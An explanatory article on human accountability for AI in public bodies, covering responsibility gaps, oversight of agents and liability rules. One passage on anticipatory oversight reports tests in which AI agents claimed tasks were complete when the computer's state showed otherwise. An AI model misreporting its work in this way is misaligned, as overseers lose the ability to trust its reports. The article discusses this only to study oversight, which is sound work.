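# Human accountability for AI in government, science and public services

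## What accountability for an AI system means

Accountability for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain and justify how they built or used the system. They answer to a body that can question them, judge their answers and impose consequences, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The system may be anything from a program that scores benefit claims to a language model that drafts letters for a ministry.

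Government use of such systems has grown quickly. US federal agencies, excluding the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the total at five times the 2023 figure. The two give different growth rates since 2024, 105% and 69%, because they start from different totals for that year. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses whose origin agencies disclosed, so the people who built a system and the officials who rely on it often work for different organisations, and each can blame the other.

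An early statement of the problem appears on a widely shared page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. The poster said that it came from internal training and that a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and found nothing. IBM's own website prints the line at the head of an article by Bonderud (2025), *AI decision-making*, citing only an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The date may well be right, but nobody has been able to confirm it.

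The argument wrongly assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations routinely separate the two. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for decisions that clerks made and she never saw. A computer could in principle make management decisions if a person answered for them. The difficulty is ensuring that someone does, and that they know enough to answer properly.

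### Moral responsibility, accountability and liability

"Responsible", "accountable" and "liable" mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, but they need to be distinguished because an AI case can easily involve one without the others.

A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it, whether or not anyone demands an account. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, but *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three conditions that most of them accept: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. Computers make control and knowledge hard to establish. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included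 software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports, and the researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person. This is usually called the problem of many hands. Some philosophers argue that AI can leave a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no human is a fitting target of blame.

Accountability requires a second party who can demand an explanation. Writers on AI often borrow Mark Bovens's account of it from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a public administration paper written with the European Union in mind rather than computers. The paper describes a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences.

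Each part of the definition excludes something. A ministry that publishes its source code is transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone until a particular body examines the code and can ask questions about it. Consulting citizens before buying a system is worthwhile, but it is not accountability, which concerns past conduct. A budget ceiling controls an agency without making it justify anything. Consequences must be possible, though they need not occur; without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is merely supplying information. He deliberately defines consequences broadly, to include both fines and public humiliation on television. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still hold an actor to account, because parliament may act on the ombudsman's report.

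Public bodies answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists political forums (parliaments, voters, the media), courts, administrative forums such as auditors and inspectors, professional tribunals, and social forums such as interest groups and clients. These forums apply different standards, so an auditor may praise a system for saving money and a court may find the same system unlawful.

When many people contributed to a decision, the forum also has to choose whom to hold to account. It can choose the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation, which means they don't have to work out who did what. Bovens considers it fairer to judge individuals, but this is much harder with a purchased AI system, because many of the people involved work for another company.

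Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty. Some rules impose it only on a defendant who took less than reasonable care (negligence), while others impose it without proof of carelessness (strict liability). *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) uses strict liability to show that a party may have to answer for a harm without being morally responsible for it. Sometimes, too, someone is morally responsible but answers to nobody in particular.

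Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's view that an AI system cannot be responsible, because it has no intentions, but can be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This does not seem enough to make the system an accountable actor on Bovens's definition, since the system has no duty to give an account before it is deleted, and the loss falls on whoever paid for the software. A current language model will produce reasons for its output if someone asks, which makes it look more like an actor than the software of twenty years ago did, but it has no money, licence or office for a forum to take away.

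### From the developer to the person affected

An AI system usually involves at least four parties. The developer builds the system. The deployer, such as a hospital or a ministry, uses it in its own work and assigns an overseer to check, correct or stop the system's outputs. The fourth party is the person affected, such as a patient, a pupil or a claimant.

| | Controls | Knows | Often cannot see |
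|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the system predicts, its training data, its default settings | How it performed in tests | What happens to individual people after the sale |
| Deployer | Where staff use it, what follows from an output, how much time they have for checks | Its own rules, caseload and complaints | How the system arrives at an output |
| Overseer | The single case | The file and the output | How often the system errs across all cases |
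| Person affected | Whether to complain or appeal | Their own circumstances | That an AI system played any part |

EU law distinguishes developers from deployers slightly differently. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, uses the term "provider" instead of "developer". Its definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, also covers a public authority that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that does this is both provider and deployer, and cannot leave the provider's duties to its contractor.

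Human oversight is any arrangement that gives a person the duty and the means to check, correct or stop an AI system. The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing "high-risk" systems between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems are subject to special duties because of their use, for example in education or access to public benefits. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, the provider must supply a system that an overseer can stop, and whose limits and output the overseer can understand, interpret and, in the case of output, disregard or reverse. Under *Article 26* of the same text, the deployer must choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and support them.

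The people in this chain who control an automated system are rarely the ones who know its effects. Designers settle in advance how the system will decide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they rarely see what its decisions do to individuals. Claimants see those effects but control almost nothing. An organisation can also be accountable to one group and not to another. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which one well-known analysis finds very accountable to the governments that authorise it and very poorly accountable to the people its decisions affect. A software company that meets every term of its contract with a ministry may likewise be poorly accountable to claimants, who have no contract with it.

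### Objective, application and consequences

Accountability for an AI system covers three things: the objective people give it, the decision to use it in a particular setting, and the consequences. A hypothetical welfare office illustrates the distinction, though public inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have examined similar real schemes.

Suppose a benefits office pays 20,000 households, 200 of which are cheating, and buys a model that flags likely fraud. The model flags 160 of the cheating households and wrongly flags 2% of the 19,800 honest ones, or 396. About seven in ten of the 556 flags are therefore wrong, even though the company selling the model can truthfully advertise that it catches 80% of fraud and clears 98% of honest claimants.

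The office asked for a model that predicts fraud, but its database has no column for fraud. The company's engineers instead trained the model to predict repayment orders, using old cases that had ended in one, and many of those households had only misread a form. Nobody at the office chose that target, and perhaps nobody noticed it. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, allows for this because it includes "explicit or implicit objectives". The engineers have to answer for the substitution, and the office has to answer for accepting the model without asking what the training cases were. The cut-off score above which the model flags a case is also a policy choice, even when it is a default setting, because a higher score would spare honest households but miss more fraud.

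The office is responsible for the decision to let a flag stop payment. It could instead have had caseworkers read the 556 flagged files, which would have taken some weeks. With an automatic stop, 396 honest households lose their income, even though the model is the same. If the company's instructions described the flags as leads for an investigation, the director who connected them to the payment system owes most of the explanation. If the company's sales staff recommended the automatic stop, they owe part of it too.

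When a payment is wrongly stopped, somebody has to notice the mistake, restore the payment, pay the arrears and remedy any further harm, such as an eviction for unpaid rent. Somebody also has to look for other households that the model flagged for the same bad reason, because a successful appeal corrects only that claimant's case. The company can correct the model, and a caseworker may be able to reopen a file, but the office is responsible for the rest. It will hear of its mistakes late or never unless claimants learn that a flag caused the stop and have somewhere to complain.

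If the affair reaches parliament, the minister has to explain herself there, even though she had never heard of the model, and she may lose her post. She is accountable without being much to blame. If the law imposes strict liability, a court may order the office to pay compensation even if every official took care. An engineer who knew about the misread forms and said nothing may deserve more blame than anyone, but no body that could hold her to account knows who she is.

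Even a diligent forum needs a standard for judging whether catching 160 cheats justifies 396 wrongful stops. In Lechterman's view, accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles that people have already settled. He thinks it cannot supply those principles, though it can expose egregious wrongdoing while the norms are still in dispute. If the office had set a limit on wrongful stops, an auditor could find that it broke the limit. If it never set one, the auditor can report the number, but people have to argue elsewhere about whether that number is acceptable.

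### Systems that advise, decide and act

The overseer's role depends on how an AI system's output leads to action. The system advises when a person sees its output and then decides, as when a welfare caseworker reads a flag on a claim and then reads the file. It decides when its output takes effect by itself, as when a flag automatically stops a payment. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. In a welfare office, it might request bank records, compare them with the claim, suspend the payment and send the claimant a letter.

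Whether an AI system advises or decides affects which legal requirements apply to it. US federal agencies have to report on testing, impact assessments and appeals for "high-impact" uses of AI, those whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The rule before 2025 was broader, covering uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the stricter category between 2024 and 2025, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agencies' reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

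That reason is only as good as the person who makes the decision, and people tend to defer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried an automated tracking system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because they thought that Aegis gave its crew information they themselves lacked. (The encyclopedia also counts relying too little on a machine as automation bias; the AI Act keeps the term for relying too much.)

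A caseworker might review each flag before a payment is stopped. If she reviews fifty flags a day and has to write a justification only when she disagrees with the model, she will probably agree with it nearly every time, and the record will still show that a human decided each case. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of that provision, finds the focus on providers inadequate because design and context also cause the bias. In this example, the office sets the caseload and decides when a justification is required, and a warning in the manual would not change either.

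With an agent, the overseer may not see the individual case. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep humans in the loop. He compared the matter to giving a gun to a child, where whoever hands it over remains responsible for what follows. Phogat's point about responsibility holds even if AI tools work as Rojas proposes, because an agency that removes the human checker is still the actor in Bovens's sense, and it will have to use logs to account for what happened. Brookings warns that when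 an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, officials may find the reasoning hard to explain or reproduce. With an agent, they would have to explain or reproduce the reasoning for every step that led to the stopped payment.

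## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible

Much of the writing on accountability for AI depends on one short argument, which authors seldom set out in full:

1. People who exercise power over others must answer to someone for how they use it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. An AI system spreads each decision over many people, and none of them has to answer for the whole of it unless somebody arranges this.
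4. So the more decisions AI systems make or shape, the more responsibility people must assign on purpose.

Concern about AI's power over people extends beyond philosophy. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on labour and capital that began modern Catholic social teaching. The National Catholic Register's *Full Text of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) presents the new encyclical as a continuation of that tradition and its concern for dignity, labour and the common good.

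Almost everyone agrees that people with power should answer for how they use it, but the principle needs a limit. A spelling checker influences millions of people, but nobody owes them an explanation of each correction. The principle applies most clearly when a decision affects someone's income, health or liberty and they cannot go elsewhere, as when a government agency decides a benefits claim.

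The conclusion is a little too strong. One director can answer for a system that makes a million decisions, so the number of assignments of responsibility need not grow with the number of decisions. But each assignment then covers more people, and a careless one does more damage.

### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it had no intentions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, apply the comparison to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. A model may play the central part in a life-or-death decision and still lack the intentions that blame requires. They therefore dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms", which they think draws attention away from the people who build and run the algorithm.

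A more practical argument, from the Blog of the APA (2023), the American Philosophical Association's site, is that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive, so a loan applicant with unusual circumstances may have no way of getting them considered. This is true of a scoring program with a fixed set of fields, but much less so of a current language model, which can read a letter about almost anything, though it still has nothing a court could take from it.

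Legal personhood would remove part of that obstacle. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied the same year. They accepted that the law could do this, since companies are already legal persons. But they objected that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would have no effective way to hold an electronic person to account.

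Suppose a haulage company registers its routing agent as a legal person, gives it €50,000 and lets it direct the lorries. The agent's instructions lead to a crash that costs the victims €2 million. The victims can recover only the €50,000, and the company keeps its profits. Owners can abuse an ordinary subsidiary in much the same way, but a subsidiary has directors whom a court can question and punish. Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall, but the insurer could not explain why the lorry was on that road.

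Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, count electronic personhood among the proposals that risk "legal solutionism". They argue that lawyers who favour such proposals may underestimate the need for human moral responsibility, or recognise it without saying how moral and social practices should change. This criticism seems right about personhood in particular, which might get a victim compensated but gives nobody a reason to build a safer system unless the people who could have built one end up paying.

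### How responsibility gets lost

The premise that computers spread responsibility owes most to Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which described four barriers to accountability.

The best-known argument is the problem of many hands, which is that responsibility is hard to assign when many people contribute to a result. No one person makes all the decisions about a piece of software. Different teams write different parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more people because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a developer often starts from a model that many people at another company built. If the general model fails in a specialised use, its maker can blame the buyer for using it there, and the buyer can blame the maker for not stating its limits.

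Bugs are another barrier to accountability, because programmers regard them as natural hazards that nobody can wholly prevent. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer model that was 94% accurate in tests, which means it would misclassify about 60 patients in every 1,000. As long as it does no worse, the developer can describe each mistake as expected. If accuracy drops, the developer can call the drop a bug, and in both cases nobody admits to having done something wrong.

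Nissenbaum's other two barriers are the computer as scapegoat and ownership without liability. People who have found one explanation for an injury tend to stop looking for others, so blaming the computer protects whoever bought it. California law now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim responsibility for them, often in terms that customers accept without reading.

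These barriers are not inherent in software. Cooper and colleagues attribute them to the way companies produce and sell it and to the mystique around computing. They regard tracing harm through a chain of reused models as a solvable technical problem. AI can also concentrate decisions. When a benefits office replaces the judgement of 300 caseworkers with one cut-off score, it becomes easier to find out who made the decision, provided that the office recorded who set the score. The premise is therefore true of many organisations as they now run, but good records can make it less true.

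### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the stronger claim that, with some machines, even a complete record of who did what would not identify a responsible person.

He began with the usual division of responsibility. A manufacturer specifies in the manual what a machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. Both rules depend on control, because it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not foresee or control. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules after leaving the factory, so the manual no longer describes what it will do.

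One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could perhaps prove that the lift would eventually reach the best average waiting time, but could not predict what it would do that morning. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for what it did.

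In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This concession deserves more weight than he gives it. Anyone who knew that the lift learned by trial and error could foresee that it would strand somebody, even though nobody could foresee that it would strand this executive. Matthias himself calls errors unavoidable in such systems. The people who chose the lift could have asked how bad the errors might be and had a manual override fitted.

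Matthias does not think a human checker solves the problem. He discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. He observes that if every such machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That rules out constant checking in the clinic, but not having a pathologist in a distant city review only the positive results, where the designers knowingly accepted more errors.

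Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, found that none could fittingly be held responsible, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, had thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

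### Replies to the gap

Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander has some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, because the commander decides whether to send it. Being in command can also make a superior responsible without control over each shot. The same argument works for a hospital director who decides to install a diagnostic system, but less well for a nurse who has to use it.

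Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes his alternative as corrective responsibility, which is forward-looking and aims to put things right. People can demand a correction even when nobody deserves blame. This is a good reason to keep a complaints office open, but it does not refute Matthias's narrower claim about blame.

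Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both camps work with too narrow an idea of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own reasons to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis |
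| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system, which outsiders find hard to examine |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits |

Matthias describes the gap in culpability, which is older than learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies also cause harm for which no individual is clearly to blame. Distinguishing the gaps matters in practice because closing one can leave another open. For example, a ministry could close the gap in public accountability by publishing a full explanation of its fraud model, but its engineers could still ignore the households that the model wrongly flags.

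Peter Königs asks why a gap in blame would be a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had argued that it gives people who can always excuse themselves less incentive to prevent harm, makes victims less likely to receive compensation, and leaves those who feel wronged with nobody to direct their anger at. Liability rules can deal with much of the first two problems, even if no one is blameworthy. The anger is harder to deal with. John Danaher calls the mismatch between people's wish to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it a "retribution gap", and it may lead people to look for a scapegoat.

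Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last ventilator. A doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years, and handing the choice to a machine could spare her that. But somebody still has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first. That person makes the tragic choice for every future pair of patients, without seeing any of them.

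A more general chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, defends two of these replies together, arguing that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Christian List argues instead that organised groups such as companies can be agents in their own right, with responsibility that does not reduce to that of any member. If he is right, a hospital can be at fault for a death even when no doctor, manager or engineer is. This view fits the way courts and regulators already work, but it can let individuals avoid responsibility by blaming the organisation, so a forum would still want to know who in the organisation made the decisions.

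### The moral crumple zone

The conclusion of the argument from growing influence is that organisations should assign responsibility, but an organisation can do this badly by naming whoever works most directly with the system. Madeleine Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the person at the controls of an automated system takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, although they had little control over what it did.

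Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do so. They made mistakes, but the system's design had left them to handle the hardest few minutes of the flight. Elish's point is about who deserves blame in such cases, which is a separate question from whom people blame in experiments.

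According to an essay on AIhub, the person overseeing an AI system absorbs work as well as blame. She corrects its errors all day, so few reach the public, and the organisation credits the system with the resulting reliability. If she quietly corrects forty wrong decisions a month, her manager sees few complaints and may conclude that the office doesn't need her.

The objection defeats any rule that requires only a name on a form, but not the broader argument, because an organisation can assign responsibility according to what each person controls. A caseworker can answer for whether she read a file if she had time to read it. If she missed errors because her manager gave her fifty files a day, the manager has to answer for them. If nobody had the power to stop the system, whoever put it into service in that condition is the person to question.

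### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that, beyond a certain level of machine autonomy, no fair division of responsibility among individuals exists. Their model concerns loops in which people and AI agents react to one another. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. The total responsibility for an outcome is 1, and four axioms govern how to divide it:

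1. **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome may bear a share.
2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given their own action and information.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one member must bear more than a trivial share.
4. **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

For each AI agent, the paper multiplies two fractions, the proportion of the agent's actions that its supervisor would not approve and the proportion of its beliefs that cannot be inferred from the supervisor's beliefs. Λ is the lowest product in the loop. The paper argues that no member, human or artificial, can foresee the loop's joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ either, so a loop of *n* members can bear at most *n*(1 − Λ) in total.

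If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the members' shares of responsibility add up to less than 1, which contradicts completeness. Nobody outside the loop can take the remainder, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only the loop's members affect. With three members, the threshold is two-thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so the three together can bear at most 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. This step does not use non-vacuity.

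The result does not cover any of the paper's three main examples. The hospital loop has a Λ of 0.175, far below two-thirds. The financial trading system has a Λ of 0.621 and exceeds two-thirds only when its autonomy is increased. In the government office, officials review every output and the AI gets no feedback within the same decision cycle, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. These values are illustrative. The paper also includes 3,000 simulated cases, which check that the model behaves as the mathematics predicts but provide no evidence about real organisations.

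Even the hospital example offers limited reassurance, because the model assumes that software can bear responsibility. The doctor's share cannot exceed 0.825, so the two AI models must bear at least 0.175. Anyone who believes that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything will see a responsibility gap here, even though the example is well below the threshold.

The axioms also conflict in cases that involve no AI. Suppose a drunk driver takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a pedestrian, and kills one. By the foreseeability axiom, his share of responsibility cannot exceed a thousandth. Nobody else foresaw the death much better, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this problem below their threshold only by assuming that the contributors' degrees of foresight add up to at least 1, which is the point in doubt.

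Real institutions don't follow these axioms. Strict liability makes people pay for harm they could not foresee. Ministers answer for decisions they did not make. When several defendants cause one indivisible injury, courts in many countries can make each of them liable for all of it, so their shares add up to more than 1. Society also sometimes accepts that an accident was nobody's fault. Matthias takes this view of a Mars rover that its operator loses in a sandstorm. The model also leaves out the hospital board that installed the loop, because by definition nobody outside the loop affects the outcome.

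Oddly, the theorem's contradiction disappears if a fourth person is added to the loop while Λ stays at 0.7, because the possible total rises from 0.9 to 1.2. Adding people therefore makes responsibility easier to assign, which is the reverse of Nissenbaum's worry, and the extra person may be exactly the powerless overseer whom Elish describes.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They associate this idea with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but Western company law has also long held organisations liable. Their work is useful for its attention to feedback. An AI agent that adapts to its reviewers within the same decision cycle is harder to predict than one that waits until the next cycle, and a designer can choose to make the agent wait.

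### Setting an agent's terms in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who delegates work to an AI agent, the "principal", set the terms of that work before the agent starts, because there is little point in having an agent if a person must approve every step, and reviewing only the overall pattern afterwards may be too late to prevent harm.

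The person overseeing an AI agent writes a "normative agenda" for it. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a matter back to her. After each period of work, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary. Most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal is wrong, but the leader is supposed to supervise students and would never have agreed to the pattern. Inspection reveals the pattern, and she adds a rule that protects supervision meetings.

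Baum and colleagues hold that a person must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if her agenda was reasonable and she inspected carefully. They call this "strict moral answerability", which requires her to give reasons to those affected but does not imply that she deserves blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for something they had an opportunity to respond to, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. The reply is that she had an earlier opportunity, when she decided what precautions to take against harm of that kind.

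This is a good answer to the part of Matthias's argument that concerns explanation. The leader chose to delegate, so a student can fairly ask her why the agent turned him away. This answer does not identify anyone to blame when everyone took care, and the paper does not claim that it does. It also does not settle who pays compensation.

Their account also assigns responsibility according to what failed. If the leader wrote a careless agenda or never read the logs, she is at fault in the ordinary way. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the provider must answer for it. Both may have to answer in full for the same harm because, in their words, "responsibility is not a pie". This contradicts the completeness axiom but fits the courtroom practice of holding each defendant liable for the whole injury.

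The authors recognise that an organisation could do all this for show, with a well-written agenda and regular inspections that change nothing. Inspection also needs evidence from sources besides the agent, because in tests they cite, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. They conclude that the principal should not yet deploy a high-risk agent if nobody can make it follow its agenda and leave readable traces.

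The account covers a single human principal. It excludes deployments with several principals, systems in which agents negotiate with one another, and cases in which the principal is an institution. It therefore leaves out most uses in hospitals and ministries, where lawyers, managers and a contractor would each write part of the agenda, and where the official who reads the logs may have no power to change that agenda.

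## Liability rules in economic models and in statute

Liability can compensate victims, and economists also value it because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, similarly argues that potential liability motivates companies to invest in testing and monitoring. The committee doesn't measure this effect, and neither do economic models. The models show what a firm would do if it wanted to spend as little as possible, and under which liability rules that would also be good for everyone else.

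### How liability works before anyone is hurt

Suppose a firm runs an AI system that has a 5% chance each year of causing €100 million of harm. A precaution, such as a second system that checks the first, would cut the chance to 1% and cost €2 million a year. Expected harm would fall by €4 million a year, from €5 million to €1 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But if the victims can't sue, the firm saves €2 million a year by skipping it.

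Under strict liability, the €4 million saving goes to the firm. Under negligence, the result depends on what counts as careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. By that test, a firm that skips this precaution is careless, and one that takes it owes nothing. In theory, then, both rules lead a firm that can pay its debts to take the precaution.

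Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining €1 million of expected harm, whereas under strict liability the firm bears it and so has a reason to consider whether it should run the system so widely, or at all.

The usual argument for strict liability in AI cases is that negligence is hard to prove. A patient who sues for negligence has to find out which precautions were available and show that the firm skipped one, but the firm holds the records. Suppose victims can prove that the system caused their injury in 60% of cases, and can also prove carelessness in half of those. Under negligence, a firm that skips the precaution expects to pay for 30% of the €5 million in harm, or €1.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Under strict liability, victims need only prove causation, so the precaution saves the firm 60% of the €4 million in harm it prevents, or €2.4 million. This is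 more than the precaution costs, so the firm takes it.

Strict liability gives the firm a stronger incentive to take the precaution here only because victims have less to prove. If carelessness were as easy to prove as causation, negligence would give the stronger incentive, because taking the precaution would free the firm from liability altogether. If victims could prove causation in only 40% of cases, the precaution would save the firm just €1.6 million under strict liability, and the firm would skip it. Removing the need to prove fault therefore does little for people who cannot show that an AI system harmed them.

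### Firms that cannot pay

All of this assumes that the firm has €100 million. If it can pay at most €30 million, anything above that falls on the victims, and the firm has no financial reason to care about it. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof", a term that Steven Shavell made standard in a 1986 paper. Assuming again that victims can prove everything they need to, its yearly sums look like this:

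| Expected cost per year | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | €5 million | €1 million | €4 million |
| Strict liability, firm can pay in full | €5 million | €1 million | €4 million |
| Strict liability, firm can pay €30 million | €1.5 million | €0.3 million | €1.2 million |
| Negligence, firm can pay in full | €5 million | nothing | €5 million |
| Negligence, firm can pay €30 million | €1.5 million | nothing | €1.5 million |

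The precaution costs €2 million, so the smaller firm skips it under either rule. Start-ups and thinly funded subsidiaries are normally in this position.

One remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Under strict liability, the firm would take the precaution once it had €50 million in assets, because 4% of €50 million is €2 million. The law could therefore get the firm to take the precaution without requiring the full €100 million, though accident victims would still be compensated for only half their losses. The minimum would also keep out small firms that might have been careful.

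With compulsory insurance, the firm doesn't need to have the money itself. An insurer that covers the full €100 million would have to charge at least €5 million a year without the precaution and €1 million with it, so the firm again saves €4 million, now in premiums, by taking it. This works only if the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the firm has even less reason to spend the €2 million than it had without insurance. Factory insurers send inspectors, and the equivalent for AI would be access to test results, logs and incident reports, which developers prefer to keep private.

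Regulators can also require precautions directly, as the EU AI Act does in some cases. This works even when a firm has no assets to pay damages, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require, whereas under liability rules the firm chooses them.

### Harm too large to compensate

Some harms would exceed the assets of any company and the capacity of any insurer, and the worst might leave no functioning courts in which to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed a way to address this in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. He would make developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable, require insurance, and allow punitive damages (damages beyond what compensation requires) when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one.

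Suppose a flaw in a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a €50 billion disaster. The expected harm is €5 million a year, but the developer would pay almost none of it. The same flaw has a 5% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that costs €10 million. If a court adds €100 million in punitive damages for each smaller accident, the developer's expected payments rise by €5 million a year, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The developer then pays for the disaster risk while the company still exists and the courts still function.

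The developer also needs cover for only €110 million, a sum insurers handle, instead of €50 billion. The firm with €30 million could not pay even €110 million, so punitive damages would do little without compulsory insurance.

Someone has to supply the figure of 1 in 10,000. If a court chose 1 in 1,000 instead, the award would be ten times larger, and expert witnesses could defend either number. The smaller accident must also have the same cause as the disaster. Otherwise developers will spend their money preventing the accidents that bring punitive damages, which may be unrelated to the risk of disaster. Weil would base the size of the award on how much precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the risk of the disaster, but a court would have to estimate that too.

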